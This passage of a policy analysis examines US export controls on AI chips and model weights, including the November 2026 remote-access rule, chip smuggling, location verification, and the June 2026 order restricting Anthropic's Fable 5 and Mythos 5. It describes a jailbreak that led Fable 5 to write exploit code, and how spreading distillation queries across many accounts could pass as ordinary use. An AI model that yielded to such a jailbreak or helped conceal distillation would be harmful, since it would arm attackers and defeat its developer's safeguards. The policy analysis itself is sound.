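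A second, older control has no minimum size. BIS now says that its ownership test always applied when a Chinese company was the buyer behind a transaction or used more than half of a data centre's compute remotely. If a site with 500 H100s rented 300 of them to one Chinese firm, the firm would have 4.7 million TPP, well under the new limit, but on this reading the operator's supplier would still have needed a licence. BIS has invited companies that broke the requirement to report themselves, though many will have believed they were acting lawfully.

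### Existing services and the February deadline

Data centres that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, a deadline that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates as 17 February 2027. Operators that want to continue must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, or they will "face future export restrictions".

Legal 500 notes that the rule does not explain what happens to an operator that applies on time but is still waiting for a decision in February. BIS would have to examine customer lists from data centres in many countries within three months, while also handling new applications from the five added countries. Operators can reasonably expect delays, and some may drop Chinese customers rather than risk their supply of chips, which would serve the rule's purpose without BIS having to decide any cases.

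The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the rule arrived. The rule does not exempt existing customers, so contracts signed beforehand get no lasting protection.

### The five added countries and the Emirates

The new country licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil apply regardless of use. BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and works with American officials, so a host government can improve its companies' chances of getting a licence. The Commerce Department also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions or a lower standing in the US system.

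Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from these country licences if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. They are not exempt from the data-centre control. An American cloud company can therefore install 50,000 chips in Johor without a licence, but it needs one to let Chinese companies use 1,000 of them. A Malaysian competitor needs a licence for both. The exemption makes enforcement easier, since BIS has more power over American companies, but it also gives those companies an advantage in five growing markets.

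The UAE keeps its more favourable terms. According to Legal 500, BIS will presume approval for most recipients there that still need a licence. The data-centre control still applies, so a listed Emirati company cannot freely rent a large cluster to a Chinese one. Steptoe describes a presumption of approval for many other countries that needed licences before November, including Saudi Arabia. On paper, Saudi applicants now face an easier test than Singaporean ones.

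The next table compares the AI Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it, with the rules now in force. Each buyer in the table wants 5,000 H100s (79 million TPP) and has no large Chinese customers.

| Buyer and location | AI Diffusion Rule | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No individual licence | No licence |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | General approval, up to 7% of its compute in one country | No licence, monthly reports |
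| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence; uses a tenth of the national cap | Licence, case by case, no cap |
| Approved Emirati company in the UAE | Licence; uses a tenth of the national cap | No licence |
| Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Presumption of refusal | Presumption of refusal |

The November rule restricts most countries less than the AI Diffusion Rule would have, and it focuses on a risk that the earlier rule handled only indirectly. Its weakness is that no ceiling applies if the information about customers is wrong. A company that deceives BIS today can keep buying chips until someone notices, whereas a national cap of 50,000 chips would limit how many it could obtain through a false declaration.

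### Whether BIS has the authority

In earlier guidance quoted by WilmerHale, BIS told companies that renting out computing power "would not be subject to the EAR", its export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The November rule avoids this problem by regulating the chips in the data centre. It treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, which fits the existing definition of that term.

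This argument is reasonable when a supplier is shipping chips abroad for a use that BIS has restricted. It is harder to apply to an operator that bought its chips two years ago and has changed nothing since. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such an operator would be violating after 90 days.

BIS's own record also suggests that it lacks power over cloud access under current law. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover such access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*), but the Senate has not. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says existing controls do not clearly reach rented compute. It favours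 the bill, with a broader definition of cloud services than the Senate version has. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found resistance from industry groups and foreign governments, which were wary of such sweeping power over a service that crosses borders.

A court may never settle the matter. The 2018 act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a regulation, and the companies with the most to gain from a lawsuit need licences from the agency they would be suing. A future administration could still abandon the theory, so the rule is less durable than a statute.

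BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. BIS still has to run the licensing and decide the cases.

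### How hosts, China and Nvidia responded

*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's government was studying the details of the rule, and that the rule could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom. The week before, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia had also begun to require a permit for exporting or transshipping American AI chips in July 2025. Power data could help inspectors find discrepancies, such as a site that reports 10,000 running chips but draws only enough electricity for 2,000.

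The state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and that its Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures. Both ministries complained that the United States was interfering in trade between China and other countries. The host countries can make the same complaint, since they have not agreed to restrict Chinese customers.

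The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. Huang's argument for keeping Chinese developers on CUDA applies to rented chips too. For the American side, remote access has one advantage over a sale, which is that an operator can cut off a tenant at once but nobody can recall a chip already sold to a buyer in Shenzhen.

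### How many chips get through

Every figure for chip smuggling is an estimate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, CNAS, 2025) gives the most cited one for 2024. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China that year at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The estimate draws on press reports of smuggling deals, resale activity and other public evidence. The range is wide mostly because Grunewald and Fist had to make assumptions about how much of the trade is never discovered.

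Epoch AI's later median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents over several years, through the end of 2025. This can be consistent with the figure of 140,000 chips for 2024. If those chips were about as fast as H100s, some 520,000 H100 equivalents remain for other years, mostly 2025, when newer chips each counted as more than one H100. Neither figure includes compute that Chinese companies rented abroad.

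Prosecutions confirm that large diversions happen, but they account for only part of the estimated total. On 8 December 2025, the day President Trump approved H200 sales to China, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people over exports through Florida that included 400 older A100s.

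A much larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. The company had sold servers worth about $2.5 billion to a buyer in South-East Asia, and prosecutors allege that the defendants conspired to send many of them to China. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud under its own law for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the final user, in transactions that a minister valued at $390 million. Singapore did not have to enforce US export rules, because lying to a supplier is already a crime there. A state that rejects the US controls can still act against false paperwork, and this may be the easiest form of cooperation to get.

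US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that operates data centres in Malaysia, of passing Nvidia chips to China, but the case remains unresolved. Megaspeed denies it, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiries had found no diversion. Megaspeed spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips within two years, according to The Tech Portal. At $30,000 each, that would be 160,000 chips, more than CNAS's median estimate of all chips smuggled in 2024. The company's ties drew wider scrutiny in late October 2026, when press reports linked Jensen Huang to a former Megaspeed executive. He resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, four days before BIS released the new rule.

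One suspicion is that the chips were sent to China without a licence, which would have been illegal throughout. Another is that they were rented to Chinese companies from Malaysia. Many lawyers thought such rentals were legal before November 2026, though BIS now disputes this where a Chinese company used most of a site. The purchases show that one little-known buyer could accumulate a very large stock of chips under the earlier rules, but they are not evidence of where the chips went.

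### Checking where the chips are

BIS has few people to investigate. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that a single American export control officer covered South-East Asia. Congress has since raised the agency's budget from about $191 million to about $235 million for 2026, but the new rule adds licences for five countries and for data centres everywhere.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If a site should hold 10,000 chips and 5% are gone, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one missing chip. Two people could check 60 serial numbers in a day. This assumes that the inspectors choose the sample and that the host government lets them in at short notice. Detecting a smaller loss takes more checks, about 600 for a loss of 0.5% at the same confidence.

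Location verification could do part of this work remotely. In the best-known design, each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 500 kilometres away:

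maximum distance = (round-trip time / 2) × signal speed

Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the fastest possible, the chip could be at most 750 kilometres from the server. A server in Singapore could thus confirm that a chip is not in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delay. The method works only if the key stays inside the chip and there are trusted servers near the sites that matter.

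The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 with a companion bill in the House, would require location verification on advanced chips within 180 days of enactment and oblige exporters to report signs of diversion to BIS. Congress had not enacted it when the November rule came out, and that rule relies on customer checks instead. Nvidia has built software that can report which country its chips are in, but customers choose whether to install it. American officials have also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments. These trackers can expose a particular route but cannot monitor hundreds of thousands of chips.

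Supporters argue that verification would let BIS approve more exports, because the agency could check buyers it now has to trust. Nvidia opposes mandatory controls in hardware, warning that attackers could exploit any built-in back door or "kill switch". A delay check needs neither, because it only reports a chip's location and cannot disable the chip. The commercial objection is stronger, because foreign buyers may prefer chips that do not report their location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

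Location checks would also fail to detect the activity that the November rule restricts. A chip in Johor that serves a customer in Shenzhen is in the location its licence specifies, so BIS would still need the operator's records to learn who is using it.

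## Controlling model weights that can be copied

Chip controls slow an outside state that wants to train its own leading model, but they do not stop it from getting one that someone else has trained. The United States has tried to prevent this in two ways. In January 2025 BIS wrote a general control on model weights, which it never enforced. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered one company to block foreigners' access to two models, then withdrew the order after 18 days.

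### Entry 4E091

BIS created the general control, entry 4E091 of the US control list, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach the threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth as much computation.

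BIS excluded published weights from its controls. It also excluded any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since foreigners could already download something better. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models that needed a licence. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had earlier advised the government to track the difference in capability between open and closed models.

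The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also covered weights produced abroad on controlled chips, including fine-tuned or compressed versions. Companies from the United States and its 18 closest partners could receive weights without a licence if they stored them outside the arms-embargoed countries, in a facility that met certain security standards. BIS warned cloud providers that training such a model for a customer from any other country carried a substantial risk of an illegal export.

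Training compute is easy to state in a rule but is a poor measure of capability. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result threefold each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026, well under the threshold. A developer that trains partly on another model's answers may need even less.

Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the government announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule only in November 2026, as Holland & Knight note. The entry was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used a different power.

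### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the same instrument BIS had used for Nvidia's H20. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

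The order applied equally to a user in Shenzhen, a Canadian on a work visa in Ohio, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account as told by David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to S&P Global (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks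 of spreading the model. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the danger, saying that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

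Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models on the exploit task, and all of them succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

If those tests are right, the order could not have kept this ability from foreigners, who could download Kimi. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had much to gain from the result. The tests also cover only what the jailbreak had produced so far. Officials may have feared that a broader jailbreak would unlock the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. But Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards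 and found them extremely strong, which is hard to reconcile with the government's case if CAISI also supplied the evaluation behind the order.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

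Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier works in over 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks they "now presented". DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them proactively. Users regained access on 1 July.

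### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds given in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an EAR provision on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

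Neither ground fits the order well. The military-intelligence provision names particular countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. On the interim controls, two Democrats and two Republicans asked in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in the act. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review, and that "is informed" letters did not need one.

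Lawyers also disputed whether Anthropic had exported anything. A user of a hosted model sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares access to a model with access to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct part of the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model would not be an export just because someone might extract the model's abilities from its answers.

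The broadest argument on the government's side, which Loveless states in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export law has always covered intangible technology and a frontier model is just the sort of dual-use item it exists to control. A narrower argument is that enough of a model's answers can transfer much of its ability, so giving access to the model amounts to releasing the technology slowly.

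Rozenshtein offers a third argument, based on the model's answers. If an answer gives a foreign user information necessary to develop a controlled cyber tool, that information may be controlled technology, and the developer has clearly released it. This argument fits the existing definitions best, but it covers only certain answers. It could justify banning all foreign use only if the developer's filters did not work, and whether they worked was in dispute.

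A control on weights alone would be easier to defend legally, but it would not affect ordinary users. Rozenshtein notes that it would mainly restrict a developer's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the developer needs to repair the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion claimed that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once the models were available again, so no court ruled on the order. Legion's lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said every company building on American AI still faced the threat of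 arbitrary disruption.

The government has therefore dropped the order but still claims the power to issue it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

### Checking customers and writing rules in advance

Nationality was a poor basis for the order because a developer often cannot see who its users are. Suppose an American software firm builds Fable 5 into a coding tool and sells the tool to a Texas hospital, where an Indian contractor uses it. Anthropic sees only the software firm's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that customers would have to trace every internal tool and automated agent that might pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model.

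The partial relief used a more practical test, which was whether an organisation was on a list. Anthropic could check this quickly, and listed organisations did not have to separate their foreign employees from the rest. This works for a model with a few hundred customers, but for a consumer product with hundreds of millions, a regulator would do better to require safeguards for everyone and check identity only for customers who want the safeguards removed.

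The June order also gave developers no way to know in advance what would trigger or end a control. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the worrying technical features and publish them in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list. Such a rule should specify which abilities matter, who tests for them and how long the test may take. It should also apply the foreign availability test to AI models by requiring a comparison with models that foreigners can already use. The House members also asked about foreign availability, which would have mattered a great deal in June if Kimi could do the same thing.

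Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the technique. A developer has an interest in the first score because a comparison with rival products will often favour the developer, so government testers would have to choose the comparison models themselves.

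A government may still need to act within hours if it learns of a serious danger. It could keep that power but make each emergency order expire after, say, two weeks unless the government publishes its reasons and the criteria for lifting the order. Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models.

The administration has chosen a voluntary process. A June 2026 executive order directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, and that the company said this sort of access process should not become the long-term default.

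The framework exempts open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, which suggests the administration may want more American ones. In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include them. For now, open-weight models receive the least review, although they are the easiest for foreigners to obtain.

### Four ways a capability spreads

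A state outside the export controls can obtain a capability without access to the model that first had it. Export licensing affects some routes to that capability more than others.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What an export licence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The full weights | Delay or stop a developer in a member state before release; nothing afterwards |
| Theft | The full weights | Set security conditions for lawful holders; the thief will not apply |
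| Training on another model's outputs | A weaker imitation | Make the developer screen its customers, if the law covers access |
| Independent development | A separate model | Nothing, although chip controls can slow it |

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only if they apply at other points.

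A licence limits theft only indirectly, by reducing the number of places that hold copies of the weights and requiring each holder to protect them. Approved recipients can still leak the weights. In 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and the weights appeared on a public forum about a week later.

The research organisation RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defined five levels of security by the attacker that each should stop:

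- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers who are looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
- Level 4 stops most operations by the leading state cyber agencies.
- Level 5 stops those agencies' highest-priority operations.

RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed protecting weights against well-funded terrorists and insiders, which is roughly level 3. That standard suits a policy aimed at non-state groups, but China could probably defeat it. Licensing exports of weights only to friendly countries does little to keep them from China if a Chinese agency can break into the developer's servers.

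In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers to many questions and train a weaker model to reproduce them. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model (2025) shows how well this can work when a company distills its own model. After training on about 800,000 examples made with R1, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

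American laboratories say foreign competitors systematically query their models on a large scale to copy the models' abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and others of this, and OpenAI has made similar complaints about DeepSeek. The American companies hold most of the evidence and benefit if governments see their rivals as copyists, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the copying contributed to the rivals' models.

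The cost is unlikely to deter anyone. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, which would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. If the questions were spread over 20,000 accounts, there would be only 500 per account, which might look like ordinary use.

A licence for access could require developers to check customers and look for coordinated accounts. Developers already have a commercial reason to do this, but a rule could make them share what they find, so that a buyer banned by one company cannot simply move to another. A copy made through such access will usually be weaker than the original, especially on tasks that depend on reasoning the developer does not show to users.

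A state that trains its own model needs no foreign weights or outputs. Only limiting its compute or slowing the movement of research ideas and people can delay it. The earlier calculations suggest that, under moderate assumptions, chip controls delay when a state reaches a given capability by about a year.

### What withholding weights buys

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI put it at about four months in May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks in July. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months.

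If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, a perfect control on closed weights keeps a new capability from foreigners for about four months after release. The licence requirement adds less delay than that, because developers of closed models do not intend to share their weights anyway. It helps only if it makes theft or leaks less likely during those months.

A simple formula gives the size of that benefit. If L is the lag in years and theft is equally likely at any time, the average time lost to theft is

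L − (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

where h = −ln(1 − p) and p is the chance of theft in a year. The calculation assumes that a thief can use the weights at once, and that without theft everyone waits for the open-weight model. The table compares a careless developer, with a 50% yearly chance of losing its weights, with a careful one at 5%.

| Open-weight lag | Average time lost, careless developer | Average time lost, careful developer | Gain from better security |
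|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13 days | 1 day | 12 days |
| 7 months | 38 days | 3 days | 35 days |
| 1 year | 102 days | 9 days | 93 days |
| 2 years | 335 days | 36 days | 299 days |

With a four-month lag, a large improvement in security delays the spread of a capability by less than two weeks on average. The benefit rises faster than the lag, because a longer lag gives thieves more time to succeed and makes each theft matter more. Better security still has other benefits, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing secret changes to a model.

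### Longer lags, defence and scarce chips

Supporters of weight controls can reply that open-weight models may fall further behind closed ones. Training a leading model costs more each year, and a company that spends billions on one may decide not to release its weights. A widening compute gap could also hold back Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open-weight models.

The estimates so far offer little support for this. Epoch AI estimated a lag of about a year in late 2024 and about three months in late 2025, but it used different methods, so the apparent fall may be partly an artefact. The three-month estimate is also much shorter than the 1.2-year delay that an eightfold compute gap produced in the earlier illustration. Distillation may explain part of this difference. Public benchmarks may explain another part, because developers can train for them, so an open-weight model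 with the same score may be less useful in practice.

The lag also starts at the closed model's release, and the developer may have used the model internally for months before then. A government that cares about how long its own agencies and companies have exclusive use of a capability should add that period to the lag.

A second reply is that defenders can use even a few months. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can give it to the makers of operating systems and browsers first, and they can fix many of the flaws before an open-weight model can find them. This was the idea behind the restricted release of Mythos 5. The extra time helps less where repairs are slow, as with old hospital equipment or industrial machinery that owners rarely update.

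The June order hindered defensive work during this time. It removed Mythos 5 from organisations that were using it for defence, and Axios notes that it left allies with weaker cyber capabilities. Eighteen days is about 15% of a four-month lag. A government that wants to use the delay for defensive work should exempt defenders, including those in friendly countries, from the first day.

The reply about chips is partly right. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on 16 H100s, or two servers. Suppose those two servers can run 100 AI agents at once. No chip control is likely to stop an attacker who needs only that many. Running 100,000 agents would take 16,000 chips, about 21 times the amount that triggers the November rule on data centres.

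A government should match the control to the harm it fears. If the harm requires a lot of compute, the government can rely more on chip controls and worry less about published weights. If a few servers are enough, as they may be for help with designing a pathogen, licensing closed weights only delays the danger until someone publishes a comparable model. In that case, the government needs safeguards against the harm itself, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or an understanding with every serious publisher of open weights.

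### Publishing weights and free speech

A licence requirement for publishing weights would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Some courts treated source code as protected speech in the encryption disputes of the 1990s, and open-weight developers could argue that weights deserve the same treatment because they publish them for other researchers to study and build on.

The government could answer a free-speech challenge by arguing that people load weights onto chips to make a machine do something, not to learn what the author thinks, so a rule aimed at what the machine can do has little to do with any message. That argument is stronger for weights than for source code, which programmers read. A model's answers look much more like ordinary speech, so a control that defined the export as those answers would invite a stronger challenge than a control on the weights file.

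Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should contain free-speech protections either way. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, when it required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and carry the burden of proof. Licensing for weights could follow the same rules. They would hinder the government little when it has a sound case, and would make it harder for officials to use licensing against a company they dislike.

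Suspicion of such misuse arose in June. Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year and that the defence secretary celebrated the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Steptoe, could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or being extremely hawkish.

Existing export law avoids part of the conflict. The EAR generally do not cover published software and technology, and 4E091 followed that approach by excluding published weights. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this exclusion to the exception for "informational materials" in sanctions law, and says Anthropic could plausibly have argued that the publication exception covered its models. That argument seems weak for a hosted model whose weights nobody outside the company has seen.

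The courts may never rule on the question if the government keeps withdrawing the controls that people challenge. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023), a long dispute over computer files for printing guns, the government asked the court to dismiss the claims as moot because the State Department no longer regulated the export of the files. The Legion case ended before a ruling for a similar reason.

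### Chinese limits on releasing models

The Chinese government can stop Moonshot AI or DeepSeek from publishing weights, which an American licence cannot do. It already has some of the legal powers it would need. In August 2020 it added some recommendation and speech technologies to its list of exports that need permission, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, but do not apply to a developer that offers no service to the public in China. Chinese companies continued to publish strong models under both sets of rules.

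Beijing has commercial reasons to allow the release of open-weight models. They win foreign users for Chinese companies that lack the chips to serve them, because those users run the models on their own chips. But China also has reasons to become more cautious. A published model that can find flaws in American software can find them in Chinese software too, and terrorists could use a published biology model against either country.

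If China did restrict its developers, that could have a larger effect than any control on closed weights. Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model is four months behind the closed frontier and the best one from anywhere else is ten months behind. Keeping the Chinese model private would delay public access to a model of that strength by six months. An American restriction on American publishers would add no delay, because people would still download the Chinese model. Once both countries have models of about the same strength, neither government can gain much delay by restraining only its own developers, so each has a reason to make its restraint conditional on the other's.

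## Writing a non-binding agreement among suppliers

One supplier's export controls fail if another supplier fills the orders they block. So far Washington has prevented much of this with the foreign direct product rule and pressure on allied governments. The alternative is a voluntary agreement among suppliers on what to control and what happens when one of them wants to sell anyway. The four existing export control regimes do this through political promises, but none lists AI chips.

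### Why governments avoid treaties

A treaty makes a country's promise more credible because breaking it would damage the country's reputation. Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, explains that states give up this credibility in an informal agreement so that they can agree quickly and quietly, avoid a visible pledge and the politics of ratification, and change or drop the deal more easily later.

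A non-binding agreement is easier to change than a treaty, which matters a lot for chips. BIS rewrote its chip thresholds a year after first publishing them. If the limits had been in a treaty, the change could have needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate and approval in other parliaments. A non-binding agreement can also be kept secret, which helps because a notice that a government has refused a sale names a customer and may draw on intelligence. Secrecy also suits governments that trade heavily with China and would rather not sign a public document aimed at it.

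Nobody can be sure how firm a non-binding promise is. Lipson discusses SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States signed but never ratified. In March 1981 the State Department indicated that the United States would respect the treaty if the Soviet Union did, but the Reagan administration kept arguing about it, and the president did not confirm the policy until late May 1982. Even then he left unclear which parts he would observe. American policy on the H20 chip changed direction faster than that, and a political promise to allies would not have prevented the reversals.

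*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes agreements by how precise they are, how strongly they bind, and how much authority they give to a third party. Export control regimes are very precise, but they bind weakly and give third parties little authority. Their lists specify lasers by the kilowatt, but members owe each other no legal duty to apply the lists, and no court or inspector checks whether they do. The controls become hard law only when members put them into their own law. For example, once the EU adds an item to its own list, exporters in all 27 member states need a licence for it.

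Guzman, a scholar of international law, finds it puzzling that states weaken their promises further by leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement. States that supply chips would not have to do this, because a political agreement can include inspections or a shared register of serial numbers without becoming a treaty.

### The rules of the four regimes

The table compares the regimes' guidelines on the points that matter most to a government whose exporter has found a buyer.

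| Design choice | Wassenaar | MTCR | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Makers or exporters of arms or industrial equipment, with effective export controls | States that all members accept, case by case | States able to supply listed items that follow the guidelines | Makers, exporters or transshippers of listed items |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
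| Strictest rule on licences | "Extreme vigilance" for the most sensitive items | Strong presumption of refusal for the largest missiles and drones | Buyers without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear work | Refusal if the member judges that the item is for chemical or biological weapons |
| Another member has refused the same sale | Report an approval afterwards | Consult first | Consult first (dual-use items) | Consult first |
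| Unlisted items | Military use in embargoed countries | Missile use | Nuclear weapons use | Chemical or biological weapons use |

Wide membership brings in rival suppliers, but it can also bring in a state that later blocks decisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement is open "on a global and non-discriminatory basis" to states that meet its criteria, and Russia was a member from the start. The Australia Group's criteria cover states that transship controlled goods as well as states that make them. Similar criteria would suit chips because they would admit Singapore or the UAE, which matter as transshipment points.

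The consensus rule protects each government from having to enforce a control it opposes, and some would not have joined without it. It also lets a single member block a control that all the others support.

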